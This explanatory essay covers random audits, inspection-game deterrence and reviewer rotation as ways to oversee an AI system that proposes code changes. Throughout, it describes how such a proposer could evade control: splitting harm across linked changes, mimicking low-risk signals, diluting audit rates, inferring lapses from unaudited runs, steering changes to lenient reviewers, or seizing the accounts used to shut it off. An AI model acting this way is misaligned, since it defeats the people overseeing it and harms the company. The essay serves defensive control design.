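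The company can counter this by drawing individual changes but auditing each one together with the changes linked to it. The auditor can then find the whole series from any of its ten pieces. The draw has a 65% chance of selecting at least one piece, and if an audit of the series has a 95% chance of catching the attack, the overall chance of catching it is about 62%. Treating the series as one item in the draw would bring that chance back to 9.5%. The auditor has to find the links without relying on the proposer.

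Timing also matters for linked changes. When an auditor examines a piece before it takes effect, the later pieces may not exist yet. If the harm appears only when all ten are in place, auditing any of the first nine reveals nothing. The company can catch the harm only if the draw selects the last piece, which again has a 9.5% chance. An auditor working at the end of the month can start from any of the ten and examine the finished result. The company might therefore use some of its audits to block individual changes and save others for reviewing the month's work.

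### A draw that the proposer can't predict or influence

The figures above hold only if the audited changes are drawn at random from all changes. If the company instead audited every twentieth change, its audit rate would still be 5%, but a proposer that could keep count would know which changes would not be audited.

Election officials have to meet similar conditions when they check a sample of paper ballots against a machine count. They must draw the sample after the votes are recorded. *Assessing the accuracy of the Australian Senate count* (2022) recommends waiting until officials have processed a batch, so that malicious software can't hide its errors in ballots that nobody will check. For the same reason, the van company should select changes to audit only after the proposer has submitted them and can no longer alter them.

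The proposer also must not be able to predict or influence the draw. Colorado's officials roll ten-sided dice 20 times at a public ceremony and enter the results into a program that picks the ballots, according to *Bernoulli Ballot Polling* (2018). This lets anyone check afterwards a selection that nobody could have predicted. The van company can't rely on a secret random number stored on its own computers if the AI system might be able to read or replace it. Simulations in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) likewise suggest that random audit dates expose selective misreporting only if the dates stay private.

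The sample must also be drawn only once. Karamuk and colleagues consider someone who holds 1,000 items, ten of them bad, and must reveal a random 100. With one draw, all ten bad items stay hidden 35% of the time. If the holder can secretly make five draws and show the best one, the chance rises to 88%. *SOBA* (2011), a method for auditing elections, therefore requires officials to choose the starting number for the draw only once. A proposer that could withdraw a selected change and resubmit it would have the same advantage, so the company should audit selected changes even if the proposer withdraws them.

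Karamuk and colleagues' protocol, NoCherry, lets others check the draw without relying on one trusted referee. The holder first registers a digital fingerprint of every item with several independent servers, under a name agreed in advance so that a second attempt would be noticeable. A few seconds later, a public network publishes a random number that determines which items the holder must reveal. If the holder can't produce a selected item, that counts as a failure. The van company could do something simpler, such as freezing the list of changes each evening and rolling dice in front of two employees.

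A random audit can't select a change that isn't on the list it samples from. *New Algorithms and Applications for Risk-Limiting Audits* (2023) gives the same warning about elections, where some ballots may escape an audit if officials don't know the total number. NoCherry shows only that the sample was drawn fairly from the registered items, so it doesn't solve this problem. In software, emergency repairs and edits to settings may bypass the pull request system, and part of the XZ Utils backdoor appeared only in the packaged releases. The company should compare the program it is running with the previous day's version and check that the listed changes account for every difference.

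### Uniform sampling and sampling weighted by risk

Uniform sampling gives every change the same chance of an audit, including many that could do little damage. Risk-weighted sampling concentrates on changes that look dangerous, which can be far more efficient against honest mistakes. Adams and colleagues illustrate the goal of Meta's risk score with an example in which flagging 10% of changes catches 60% of those that cause incidents. A uniform audit of 10% would include only about 10% of the incident-causing changes.

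But weighting gives a proposer that knows the signs of low risk an incentive to imitate them in a harmful change. RADAR's AI reviewer, for example, counts the removal of unused code as a sign of safety, though it reads the code as well as the description, so a false label alone shouldn't be enough. Changes reviewed by RADAR led to incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of other changes, which is encouraging about honest work. But RADAR's rules had already excluded many risky changes, and the figure doesn't show how RADAR would handle a proposer trying to look safe.

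Models of auditing as a game take this response into account. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2014) models an auditor with too few inspectors, who sets the chance of inspecting each target, and an attacker who then chooses the best target for it. If the auditor inspects only the most valuable targets, the attacker may choose another. In simulations of database auditing, *Get Your Workload in Order* (2018) found that auditing wherever the expected benefit was greatest tended to do very poorly. Setting the audit limits at random did better than the other simple policies, but worse than a policy designed around the attacker's response.

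A minimum audit rate for every class of change keeps much of the benefit of weighting without leaving any class unchecked. Suppose the van company receives 500 changes a month, rates 50 of them as high-risk and can audit 50, and that 60% of accidentally harmful changes are in the high-risk class.

| How the company uses its 50 audits | Chance of auditing an accidentally harmful change | Chance of auditing a harmful change made to look low-risk |
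|---|---|---|
| Same rate for every change | 10% | 10% |
| High-risk changes only | 60% | 0% |
| 5% of low-risk changes, and the rest on high-risk ones | 35% | 5% |

With the minimum audit rate, a proposer can lower its chance of an audit by looking harmless, but not to zero. The company can also find out whether its risk ratings are wrong. At 5%, it would audit about 135 changes rated low-risk in six months. If 2% of all changes with that rating were harmful, the sample would include at least one of them about 93% of the time.

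*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a method with a mathematical guarantee. An expert audits every decision where the AI system's confidence is below a threshold and spot-checks the rest at a minimum rate. Each error found in a spot check raises the threshold, so the expert audits more decisions. At a 5% spot-check rate, each such error represents about 20 errors, and the method weights it accordingly.

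Gibbs and colleagues prove that the expected share of errors that escape an audit stays close to a chosen target. The gap is at most (1/η + 1/γ) / N, where η sets the size of each adjustment to the threshold, γ is the minimum audit rate, and N is the expected number of errors. This holds even if the AI system adapts to earlier audits, and however poor its confidence scores are. But if the minimum rate is 5%, 1/γ is 20, so N must exceed 400 for the formula to guarantee a gap of five percentage points or less. The formula guarantees nothing about a single harmful change, and the proof assumes that the auditor is always right.

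## Random deep audits: when the threat of one deters

At a 5% audit rate, the van company has less than a 5% chance of catching any particular harmful change. The audits could still protect the company if the prospect of an audit kept the AI system from submitting the change at all. Such deterrence depends on what the system expects to gain or lose before it submits anything, and it is harder to measure than detection. If the auditors find nothing for six months, they may have deterred every harmful change, missed several, or been checking a system that never had any reason to submit one.

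### The inspection game

Game theorists study deterrence with the inspection game, which they have applied to arms control, tax auditing and fare evasion. An inspector decides whether to check, and the other player decides whether to break a rule, each without seeing the other's choice. In *Inspection and crime prevention*, Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang (2013) describe an inspector who wants the other player to comply but would rather not pay for an inspection, and a player who would rather break the rule if there are no inspections.

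In the van company's version, the company loses 1 for each audit and 20 for each harmful change that takes effect. The proposer gains 1 if a harmful change takes effect and loses 9 if an audit exposes it. For the table, we assume for now that every change passes ordinary review and that an audit always recognizes harm.

| | Company audits | Company doesn't audit |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer sends an honest change | Proposer 0, company −1 | Proposer 0, company 0 |
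| Proposer sends a harmful change | Proposer −9, company −1 | Proposer 1, company −20 |

Call the proposer's gain from success G, its loss if caught L, and the chance that the company catches it p. A harmful change then brings the proposer, on average,

(1 − p)G − pL

An honest change brings 0, so the proposer gains nothing by sending a harmful one when

p ≥ G / (G + L)

With G = 1 and L = 9, the threshold is 10%. At exactly that rate, the two choices are equally good for the proposer, so the company should audit slightly more often.

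If an audit detects only a fraction d of the harmful changes it examines, the required audit rate is the threshold divided by d.

| Loss if caught, when success is worth 1 | Chance of being caught that deters | Audit rate needed if audits recognize 95% of harm | Audit rate needed if they recognize 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 53% | 100% |
| 4 | 20% | 21% | 40% |
| 9 | 10% | 10.5% | 20% |
| 99 | 1% | 1.1% | 2% |

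Ordinary review doesn't change these figures if the proposer loses nothing when a change is rejected. An engineer who rejects 80% of harmful changes reduces both the proposer's chance of success and its chance of reaching an audit and losing 9. Both fall by the same factor, so the threshold doesn't change. An exhausted engineer lets more harm through, but the proposer is no easier or harder to deter.

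If her rejections carried the full penalty, they would be enough to deter harmful changes. Even at her worst, she catches 20% of them on the assumed fatigue curve, twice the threshold. But she also rejects honest changes for ordinary bugs, and the company can't cut off a proposer for every bug. A deep audit allows enough time to establish what a change does, so it is a fairer basis for a severe penalty.

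### Why neither player settles on one choice

Suppose the company decided each week whether audits were worth the money. If it never audited, the proposer would do best to send harmful changes. The company would then do best to audit everything, the proposer would switch to honest changes, and the company would have no reason to keep paying for audits. Whichever pair of choices they start from, one of them gains by switching, so the game has no equilibrium in pure strategies, in which each player always does the same thing.

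The game does have an equilibrium in which both players act at random. The company audits 10% of changes, which leaves the proposer indifferent between harmful and harmless changes. The proposer makes 5% of its changes harmful, which leaves the company indifferent about auditing, because the expected loss from skipping an audit is then 0.05 × 20 = 1, the same as the cost of an audit. Each player's rate depends on the other player's payoffs.

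In equilibrium, a tougher penalty reduces audits but not harm, as Tsebelis pointed out when he applied the game to crime. If the company raises the proposer's loss from 9 to 19, the equilibrium audit rate falls to 5%. The proposer still makes 5% of its changes harmful, because the expense of an audit and the company's loss from a harmful change are the same as before. Pradiptyo later rebuilt the game with evidence mainly from Britain and, according to Kolokoltsov and colleagues, likewise found that harsher punishment made enforcement less likely.

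The result depends on what the inspector gains from catching someone. In Kolokoltsov and colleagues' version, the inspector keeps the fine, so a larger fine makes inspections more rewarding and violations rarer. A company that cuts off an AI system collects nothing, so it is closer to Tsebelis's case.

### Announcing the audit rate

The company can avoid this equilibrium by committing to an audit rate in advance. If it announces that it will audit slightly more than 10% of changes whatever happens, and the proposer believes it, the proposer does best by sending only honest changes. The company then loses about 0.1 per change to audits, compared with an average of 1 per change in the equilibrium without commitment. The proposer gets 0 in both cases.

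The mathematician Michael Maschler described this advantage in 1966. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) explains how an inspector could commit by using a roulette wheel, or any other device whose odds the other side can verify, to decide when to inspect.

The company has to keep auditing a proposer that seems to be behaving well, which is difficult because a manager looking at a year of clean audits will see an easy way to save money. If the proposer expects the manager to cut the audits, announcing them deters nothing. The audit rate should therefore be a standing rule that no single manager can quietly suspend.

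Commitment also makes larger penalties useful again. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) prove in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* that an auditor who commits to a policy is never worse off with a larger penalty. The auditor can lower the audit rate in proportion and get the same behavior for less money. In the van company's game, raising the loss from 9 to 19 would let the company commit to an audit rate of 5% instead of 10%.

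But their model treats the penalty as income for the auditor. In the model of Blocki and colleagues, a harsher punishment also burdens the auditor, whether or not anyone is punished, because employees become fearful and the organization has to keep spare staff in case it suspends someone. The van company would similarly have to pay for a backup, because it can credibly threaten to cut off the AI system only if someone else can plan the routes the next morning.

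### When the number of audits is fixed

Auditors have limited hours, so a company may find it easier to promise a fixed number of audits than a percentage. A fixed number can greatly weaken deterrence if the proposer can count the audits. Von Stengel analyzes a game in which the inspector has m inspections to use over n periods, and the other player sees each inspection. The game ends when the inspector catches a violation.

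Suppose a company can audit one of ten changes, and a proposer wants to get one harmful change through, gaining 1 if it succeeds and losing 9 if it is caught. Under von Stengel's formula, while the audit is unused and n changes remain, the company audits the next change with probability 1/(n + 9). Each of the first nine changes then has a 1 in 19 chance of being audited, and the tenth has a 10 in 19 chance. The company saves the audit for the last change more than half the time because the audit deters only until it is used. If the company commits to this schedule, the proposer behaves honestly while the audit remains and sends the harmful change as soon as it is gone. The proposer succeeds 9 times in 19, about 47%.

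Auditing each change independently, with a probability just over 10%, would deter the same proposer completely and use about one audit per ten changes on average. The workload would be uneven, though, with three audits in some weeks and none in others. If the company needs a fixed number, it could instead pick one of the ten changes in a secret draw and reveal which one it audited only after all ten were in, so that the proposer could never be sure the audit had already happened.

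Von Stengel shows that the best inspection schedule doesn't depend on how many violations have already succeeded, provided the penalty is proportional to what each violation is worth. The company can therefore use the schedule for its review gate without knowing what its reviewers have missed.

A fixed budget can also fail because too many proposers break the rule at once. Das and colleagues model people who claim a benefit and may misstate what they qualify for, as applicants might understate their savings to receive Supplemental Security Income, an American welfare payment. They assume that applicants settle on whichever equilibrium is worst for the auditor. If the budget is at or below a threshold, one equilibrium under every possible audit policy is for everyone to claim the highest benefit. The threshold is the number of applicants multiplied by

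(highest benefit − next highest benefit) / penalty

Suppose that 1,000 people can claim $500 or $600, and that the penalty for a false claim is $1,000. The threshold is 100 audits. With only 60 audits and everyone claiming $600, each person has a 6% chance of being audited, so a false claimant gains $100 and faces an expected penalty of $60. If only 100 people claimed $600, all of them honestly, the same 60 audits would cover 60% of those claims and deter a lone cheat, whose expected penalty would be about $600. Above the threshold, the auditor can rule out the equilibrium in which everyone claims $600 by committing to move its audits to the highest claims if too many appear. Below the threshold, the best policy is to use every audit on the highest claims, which recovers some money but no longer deters false claims.

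This matters for AI systems because copies of one model are likely to act alike. If the van company runs 20 copies and one finds that it gains from submitting harmful changes, the others may well behave the same way in the same circumstances. A proposer can also lower the chance that any one change is audited by submitting more of them. Fifty audits a month cover 10% of 500 changes but only 5% of 1,000, so a proposer with a gain of 1 and a loss of 9 could escape deterrence by submitting many harmless changes along with one harmful one. A rate limit prevents this, which is a reason to use rate limits and audits together.

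### What a proposer can learn from a lack of audits

A proposer that doubts the announced audit rate can compare it with how often it has been audited. *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (Lukyanov, 2026) models a firm that doesn't know whether its inspector can audit at the normal rate or lacks the capacity and rarely completes an audit. Each period without an audit gives the firm more reason to believe that the inspector lacks capacity.

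Suppose the AI system behaves as if it were 90% confident that the company audits 20% of changes, with a 10% suspicion that the audit team has shrunk and covers only 2%. Each unaudited change multiplies the odds on the lower rate by 0.98/0.80, or 1.225, because a change is more likely to go unaudited at that rate. After 12 unaudited changes in a row, the system's expected audit rate should drop from 18% to just under 10%, which no longer deters a proposer with a gain of 1 and a loss of 9. Even a company that really audits 20% of changes will skip 12 in a row about 7% of the time.

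Lukyanov calls the result a capacity trap. The inspector has every reason to audit as hard as possible, and does, but the firm no longer expects audits and breaks the rules anyway. He proves that a long enough run of missed audits leads to the trap under certain conditions, but he doesn't prove that this usually happens. In his numerical example, the run that guarantees the trap ranges from 61 missed audits, if the players care little about the future, to 9,892, if they care about it a great deal. The trap could begin after far fewer missed audits, or a completed audit could interrupt it.

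In the model, an audit that finds nothing still helps, because it shows the firm that the inspector can carry one out. A company that reports only the harm it finds loses this benefit. It could publish last month's full list of audits, including the clean ones, and keep this month's selection secret. Lukyanov also finds that raising the lowest audit rate, while lowering the highest to keep the same initial average, slows the loss of confidence during a run of missed audits. For the van company, this would mean protecting a minimum number of audits in its busiest weeks instead of making up missed ones later.

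### Audits of village roads in Indonesia

Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, tested the threat of an audit on people in a field experiment covering 608 Indonesian villages, each about to surface a road with money from a national program. A typical village received about $8,800, more than its government's usual budget for a year. Olken randomly selected whole subdistricts, containing 283 of the villages, so that news of the audits wouldn't spread to unselected neighbors. After the program had set the budgets, but before construction began, officials in the selected villages learned that the government audit agency would certainly audit their project. In the other 325 villages, the chance of an audit stayed at about 4%.

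The auditors would read their findings aloud at an open village meeting. Prosecutions were rare, so the officials mainly risked public embarrassment, having to return the money, and losing future projects.

To estimate how much money went missing, engineers dug samples from the finished roads, measured the sand, rock and gravel, and checked local prices and wages. They compared the likely cost with what each village had reported spending. They also built four short test roads to measure how much material is lost in normal construction, so that they wouldn't count that loss as theft.

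Across all the villages, about 24% of the money was missing. The certainty of an audit reduced the missing share by about eight percentage points. The engineers took their measurements before the final round of audits, although the auditors had already visited one village in each selected subdistrict to prove that the threat was real. Much of the reduction must therefore have come from officials expecting an audit rather than being caught by one. In the working-paper version of *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken judged the reduction more than large enough to make the audits cost-effective. In the same villages, he also invited hundreds of residents to the meetings where officials accounted for the money, but this had little effect on the total missing.

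Even when an audit was certain, almost 20% of the money disappeared. Olken suggests that this was partly because the auditors mostly found faults in procedure and seldom had proof of theft. In terms of the inspection game, the audit rate was 100%, but the chance that an audit would lead to a serious loss for the person audited was much lower.

Officials in the audited villages also gave more of the project's jobs to their relatives. Olken reads this as suggestive evidence that one kind of corruption can replace another. Hiring a cousin leaves no gap between reported and actual spending, so audits of the accounts were poorly suited to stopping it. Similarly, if the van company's auditors always compared route records, a proposer would have more to gain from harm that wouldn't appear in those records. Varying what the auditors check would reduce that incentive, though each audit would probably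 take longer.

The experiment compared a 4% chance of an audit with a guaranteed audit, so it doesn't directly show whether raising a rate from 5% to 10% would deter anyone. It matters here mainly because it shows that a believable threat changed behavior by a useful but limited amount, even among officials who had little reason to fear prison.

### Whether the threat works on an AI system

The village officials knew that auditors were coming, had something to lose and expected to be there when the findings came out. None of these conditions is guaranteed with an AI system.

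To be deterred, the system first needs information about the audit rate. The company can state the rate in the system's instructions, but the system may have learned most of its behavior before anyone wrote them. If it starts each task without a memory of earlier ones, it can't learn the rate from experience either. The company can test whether the announcement matters by giving the system the same tasks in an isolated copy of the program and announcing audit rates of 0%, 10% and 50%. If the system submits harmful changes equally often at all three rates, the threat is not restraining it. Such a test needs many trials if harmful changes are rare, and the system may behave differently if it recognizes the test.

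Training offers a way around this requirement. In Kolokoltsov and colleagues' evolutionary version of the inspection game, people copy others who seem to be doing better instead of calculating, so violations spread or die out depending on how much violators have gained. Training an AI system on the results of its submissions could work similarly. The system wouldn't need to know the audit rate, because the developer would reinforce whatever scored well under that rate.

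The system also has to have something to lose. It need not fear a penalty as a person would, but its submissions have to change when the consequences do. The possible penalties differ greatly in this respect:

- **Rejection** costs the proposer only the change itself. L is then 0 and the threshold is 100%, so a small chance of success is enough to make an attempt worthwhile.
- **Loss of access** matters to a system that pursues a goal over many tasks, because it could no longer do so. A system that treats each task separately loses nothing.
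- **Retraining** could deter a system that acts to preserve its present aims. But the same tendency would give it a reason to conceal harm as well as to avoid it. For any other system, retraining is a repair and not a threat.
- **Withdrawal**, in which the company stops using the model altogether, is the most severe penalty and the hardest to threaten credibly, since the company has to do without the model too.

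Loss of access can deter a proposer even when a single violation would be profitable. In Lukyanov's model, a detected violation ends the relationship, so the firm may comply now to protect what it could earn later. But compliance earns the firm nothing in the model, so it protects only the chance to profit from later violations. A long clean record may therefore mean only that the proposer hasn't yet had an opportunity worth the risk.

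A penalty may work better on the AI system's developer than on the system itself. The developer would probably test the system more carefully to avoid losing contracts and its reputation. This can work even if the system doesn't care about anything, but the company has to be able to trace a harmful change to the developer's product rather than to the company's own instructions.

Finally, the system proposing changes has to expect to still be in use when the penalty arrives. Suppose that the company audits changes a month after they take effect, and that the system keeps its gain even if the auditors catch it. The system then expects G − pL from a harmful change, so the threshold audit rate becomes G/L, or about 11% for a gain of 1 and a penalty of 9. If there is also a 50% chance that the developer will have replaced the system by then, the expected penalty halves and the threshold doubles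 to 22%. If the expected penalty for being caught is smaller than the gain, no audit rate is high enough to deter the system. Auditing sooner helps because the company can stop the system from keeping the gain and can impose the penalty while the system is still in use.

### What retraining on caught cases might favor

Retraining may reduce harm even if the threat of it doesn't deter anything. But auditors can supply only the examples they have caught, so the system may learn to avoid those and keep producing the rest.

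Suppose an AI system sends 100 harmful changes. Half of them delete records, and audits recognize 90% of these. The other half weaken permission checks, and audits recognize 10%. If retraining reduces each kind in proportion to how easily audits recognize it, 5 of the first kind and 45 of the second remain. A company that audited every change would see the number it caught fall from 50 to 9, and might conclude that it had removed more than four-fifths of the problem when it had removed only half. The remaining changes would also be much harder to find.

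The deterrence threshold suggests how this could happen. Suppose a developer scores each approved change +1 and each change that fails an audit −9, and the company audits 20% of changes. Changes that delete records fail an audit 18% of the time and score −0.8 on average, while changes that weaken permission checks fail 2% of the time and score +0.8. Training would discourage the first kind and encourage the second, even though the average chance of being caught across both kinds is 10%, which equals the threshold. To discourage all harmful changes this way, the company would have to exceed the threshold for each kind separately, including the kinds its auditors recognize least often.

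Retraining might generalize better than this. A system that learns not to delete records could also become less likely to cause other kinds of harm. The company can test this by using one auditing method only to measure the results, not for training. If harm falls as much by that measure as by the others, the improvement is probably real. Once the company trains on what that method finds, it needs a new method for measuring results.

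### When one success is enough

In the calculations so far, success is worth at most about as much as the proposer stands to lose. Some harmful changes could be worth far more. If success is worth 1,000 to the proposer and it still loses 9 if caught, the threshold is 1,000/1,009, or just over 99%. An audit rate of 10% would make no practical difference to the proposer's decision.

A successful change may also leave the company unable to impose the penalty. Suppose a change gave the AI system control of the company's accounts, including the ones the company would use to shut it off. The auditors might discover this the next day, but the company could no longer carry out its threat. Other changes leave the penalty intact but can't be undone. If a change erased the only copy of a customer's data, cutting off the proposer afterwards would not bring the data back.

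Random audits therefore work best against harm that the company can reverse and that the proposer would have to repeat to gain much. The company would need to audit every change to access rights, backups or the review gate itself before the change takes effect. This is feasible only if such changes are few, so the company also has to limit what the AI system may change.

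## Rotating and randomly assigning reviewers

A proposer that can't predict which changes the company will audit may still know who will review them. Knowing the reviewer helps the proposer if some reviewers miss more problems than others, or if one is tired after a long day. Teams rotate reviewers, by schedule or at random, for three purposes, and an arrangement that serves one may not help with another.

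### Rest, secrecy and distance

The simplest purpose of rotation is to give reviewers rest. An engineer who reviews the AI system's changes on Monday might write code on Tuesday and return to reviewing on Wednesday. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people who oversee AI agents rotate between tasks, or alternate between doing the same task with and without AI help. They also suggest splitting long or high-stakes oversight into shifts. If someone misses a planted error, the employer could respond with a break, a rotation or retraining. Scheduled breaks and rotations don't depend on a reviewer noticing that she is tired. However, Mitchell and colleagues did not test whether rotated reviewers catch more errors.

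Rotation can also keep a proposer from knowing who will review a change. Without that knowledge, the proposer can't wait for a lenient reviewer or tailor the description to one person's habits.

Rotation is also meant to keep a reviewer from trusting one proposer too much. After approving 200 sound changes from the routing system, an engineer may stop comparing its descriptions with its code. A colleague who has seen few of its changes has less reason to assume the next one is fine.

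A fixed schedule gives reviewers rest and can limit how long each one deals with the same proposer, but it doesn't hide who is on duty. Keeping the schedule secret helps only briefly, because proposers can soon work out a weekly pattern from the names on past approvals.

Drawing a reviewer at random for each change keeps the proposer from predicting who will review it, but doesn't guarantee reviewers any rest. If 125 changes a day go to five reviewers at random, each gets 25 on average, but a given reviewer will get more than 30 about one day in nine. The company could give each reviewer exactly 25, but a proposer that had seen the day's earlier assignments could then work out who would get the last ones. A random draw also does little to limit reviewers' trust in an AI system that submits most of the changes, since all five will soon have approved hundreds of them.

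### Five reviewers with different catch rates

Suppose the van company has five reviewers, who catch 90%, 90%, 80%, 70% and 40% of harmful changes. A proposer that can pick its reviewer will pick the last one, and a harmful change then passes 60% of the time. If the company assigns reviewers at random, the chance is the average of the five miss rates:

(10 + 10 + 20 + 30 + 60) / 5 = 26%

The proposer can exploit reviewers' catch rates without knowing them, because past decisions show who approves nearly everything. An AI system trained on approvals could come to favor that reviewer without planning to.

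Random assignment loses its value if the proposer can see the assignment before submitting. If the company draws one reviewer each morning and posts the name, the proposer can wait for the 40% reviewer, which takes five working days on average, and raise its chance of success back to 60%. The company should therefore draw the reviewer after the proposer submits, and keep the same reviewer if the proposer withdraws and resubmits the change. Absences can also make the draw more predictable. On a day when only the 70% and 40% reviewers are at work, a harmful change passes 45% of the time.

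Similarly, a resubmitted change should go back to the person who rejected it, or at least carry a record of the rejection. If each resubmission went to someone new, all five reviewers would have to reject a harmful change to stop it. If their decisions were independent, the change would eventually pass 82% of the time.

Random assignment stops a proposer from exploiting the weakest reviewer, but that person still reviews a fifth of the changes. If the company moved this reviewer, whose catch rate is 40%, to other work, the average chance of a miss would fall from 26% to 17.5%. The other four would each review about 31 changes a day instead of 25. If they tired at the rate assumed earlier, the chance would rise only to about 19%. Helping or replacing the weakest reviewer is therefore worthwhile even when assignment is random.

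### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best field evidence on stopping people from choosing their own reviewers comes from environmental audits. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Industrial plants there had to hire and pay private auditors to measure their pollution. The plants paid about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, less than a proper audit would have cost at most plants, which suggests that auditors often skipped some measurements.

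The experiment randomly placed about half of 473 plants under new rules. The researchers assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the colleges' earned more.

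Under the old rules, auditors falsely reported that pollution was within the legal limit in 29% of cases. The new rules cut these false reports by 80%. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once reported higher pollution under the new ones, so the improvement didn't come just from a change in who did the audits. The plants also polluted less under the new rules, and the dirtiest plants improved most.

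The improvement can't be attributed to random assignment alone, because the plants under the new rules were subject to all the changes together. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. Rechecks are a weak incentive if a plant can still choose its auditor, since a reputation for leniency brings in business. Random assignment isn't enough either if the fee doesn't cover the cost of the measurements.

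The old rules already barred an audit firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row. False reports were still common, so forcing plants to change auditors seems to have done little while they could choose the next auditor themselves.

The van company's AI system doesn't pay the engineers who review it, so their conflict of interest is weaker. But a manager whose bonus depends on the number of approved changes would have a reason to send changes to a lenient colleague. Assigning reviewers centrally removes that option, and deep audits can serve as the rechecks.

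### Bribery experiments and financial auditors

Laboratory experiments can isolate the effect of changing partners. In *Staff Rotation* (Abbink, 1999), students at the University of Bonn played 30 rounds of a game in which a player acting as a firm could offer a bribe to a player acting as an official. The official could then decide honestly or favor the firm, which cost the official a little and took money from everyone else in the session. Accepting a bribe carried a 0.3% risk that both players would lose their earnings. In one version the pairs stayed together throughout, and in the other the computer matched firms and officials at random each round.

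Random matching reduced the average bribe by 44%. Officials made the harmful decision in 14% of rounds, compared with 43% when the pairs were fixed. Firms could no longer reward a helpful official in the next round, and officials were less likely to return a favor even after a bribe.

Later experiments broadly support the effect on officials, but the results for firms vary. *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany* (Bühren, 2020) found that officials in both countries returned favors less often when paired with strangers, and that German firms offered fewer bribes. *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle* (Fisar, Krčál and colleagues, 2020) studied officials who had committed to returning favors. Rotation didn't change how many firms offered bribes, but officials accepted fewer and made fewer harmful decisions.

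These experiments tested deliberate exchanges of favors, whereas an engineer who trusts the routing system too much gets nothing in return. They are better evidence about a proposer that tries to win one reviewer's trust, for example by sending her easy, well-explained changes before a harmful one. Random assignment makes this less useful because a different reviewer may get the harmful change. The effect might be smaller in a team of five than in the laboratory. Abbink's players met only three possible partners, but they didn't know that and couldn't recognize them. A proposer that sees five familiar names on its approvals could build trust with all of them.

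Financial auditing offers evidence on rotation in ongoing working relationships. American law requires the lead partner on a public company's audit to be replaced after five years, although the company can keep the same audit firm. Research on whether this helps is mixed. In China, Lennox, Wu and Zhang found that auditors required more corrections to companies' accounts in a partner's last year before mandatory rotation and in the successor's first year. In the United States, Gipper, Hail and Leuz found no sign that audits got worse the longer a partner stayed, and little benefit from bringing in a new one. The Chinese result suggests that people may work more carefully when they know a successor will soon examine what they approved. The van company could encourage such care by having each new reviewer recheck a few of the previous reviewer's approvals.

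### Limiting the chance of any one pairing

The simplest kind of random assignment gives every reviewer equal odds of being chosen, but it ignores expertise. Academic conferences have worked on this problem because they must match thousands of papers with suitable reviewers, and some reviewers try to influence the match. A reviewer might misstate her interests so that she can praise a friend's paper or reject a rival's.

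In *Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments*, Jecmen, Zhang and colleagues (2020) limit the probability of assigning any given reviewer to any given paper to at most q. The organizers score each reviewer-paper pair by how well the reviewer's expertise and interests fit the paper. The usual method picks the assignment with the highest total score. Their algorithm instead finds the probabilities that give the highest expected total within the limit. It then randomly draws an assignment that matches those probabilities and gives each paper the right number of reviewers without overloading anyone.

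The researchers tested a cap on each reviewer's chance of being assigned any given paper, using similarity scores reconstructed from a 2018 machine-learning conference with 911 papers and 2,435 reviewers. With the cap at 50%, the assignments kept 90.8% of the best possible total similarity. In a simulation of the usual method, the reviewer who was the eighth-best match for a paper never got it when she behaved normally, but she could guarantee getting it by misstating her interests. With the cap, her chance never exceeded 50%. Nobody can measure how much manipulation the method would prevent at a real conference, because the organizers don't know who is cheating.

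In code review, the proposer is the one that might influence the match, for instance by adding an edit to a file that its preferred reviewer knows well. The table applies the limit to the van company's five reviewers. The middle column assumes that the company favors its best reviewers as far as the limit allows, and the last column assumes that the proposer has completely reversed that preference.

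| Highest chance of getting any one reviewer | Harmful change passes if the company controls the match | Harmful change passes if the proposer controls the match |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 26% | 26% |
| 30% | 15% | 34% |
| 50% | 10% | 45% |
| 100% | 10% | 60% |

With a low limit, the company loses some of its best matches but is protected if the proposer can manipulate the matching. With five reviewers, the limit can't go below 20%, which gives everyone an equal chance of being assigned. At 50%, the two best reviewers would split all the changes and soon tire, so the company would also have to limit each person's workload. A limit of around 30% looks like a reasonable compromise for these five, provided the company knows their catch rates.

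### The cost of unfamiliar reviewers

So far, each reviewer in the example has had a single catch rate for all code. In practice, an engineer who has worked on the route planner for years will probably catch more of its defects than a colleague who usually handles invoices. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites research in which familiarity with the changed code was among the strongest predictors of how many defects reviewers found.

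Reviewers who are new to the code also need more time. If one needs 30 minutes for a 100-line change instead of the 20 assumed earlier, she can review eight changes in four hours instead of 12. The company then loses a third of its review throughput, even if she catches as many problems.

But always choosing the expert has drawbacks too. Hajari, Malmir and colleagues (2023), in *Factoring Expertise, Workload, and Turnover into Code Review Recommendation*, examined five large open-source projects in which the busiest fifth of reviewers did 75% to 84% of the reviewing. They replayed more than 80,000 reviews, each time replacing one reviewer with the person a given rule would have picked. They measured how many of the changed files the reviewers already knew, how unevenly the work was spread, and how many files were at risk because at most one active developer knew them.

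| Rule for choosing the reviewer | Reviewers' knowledge of the files | Concentration of work | Files at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person who has reviewed the files most | +15% | +7% | +60% |
| Person who knows the fewest of the files, but at least one | −41% | −20% | +72% |
| Recent expert with few open reviews | +7% | −11% | +46% |
| Combined rule | +3% | −12% | −28% |

Assigning reviews to people so they would learn the code raised the number of files at risk, because many of them soon left the project. The combined rule picks a learner who is likely to stay when no more than two people know one of the files. Otherwise, it picks a recent expert with few open reviews.

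Hajari and colleagues did not test purely random assignment, and reviewers who know 41% fewer of the files won't necessarily catch 41% fewer problems. Still, the simulation suggests that a team can spread work and knowledge without giving up expertise if it chooses reviewers carefully.

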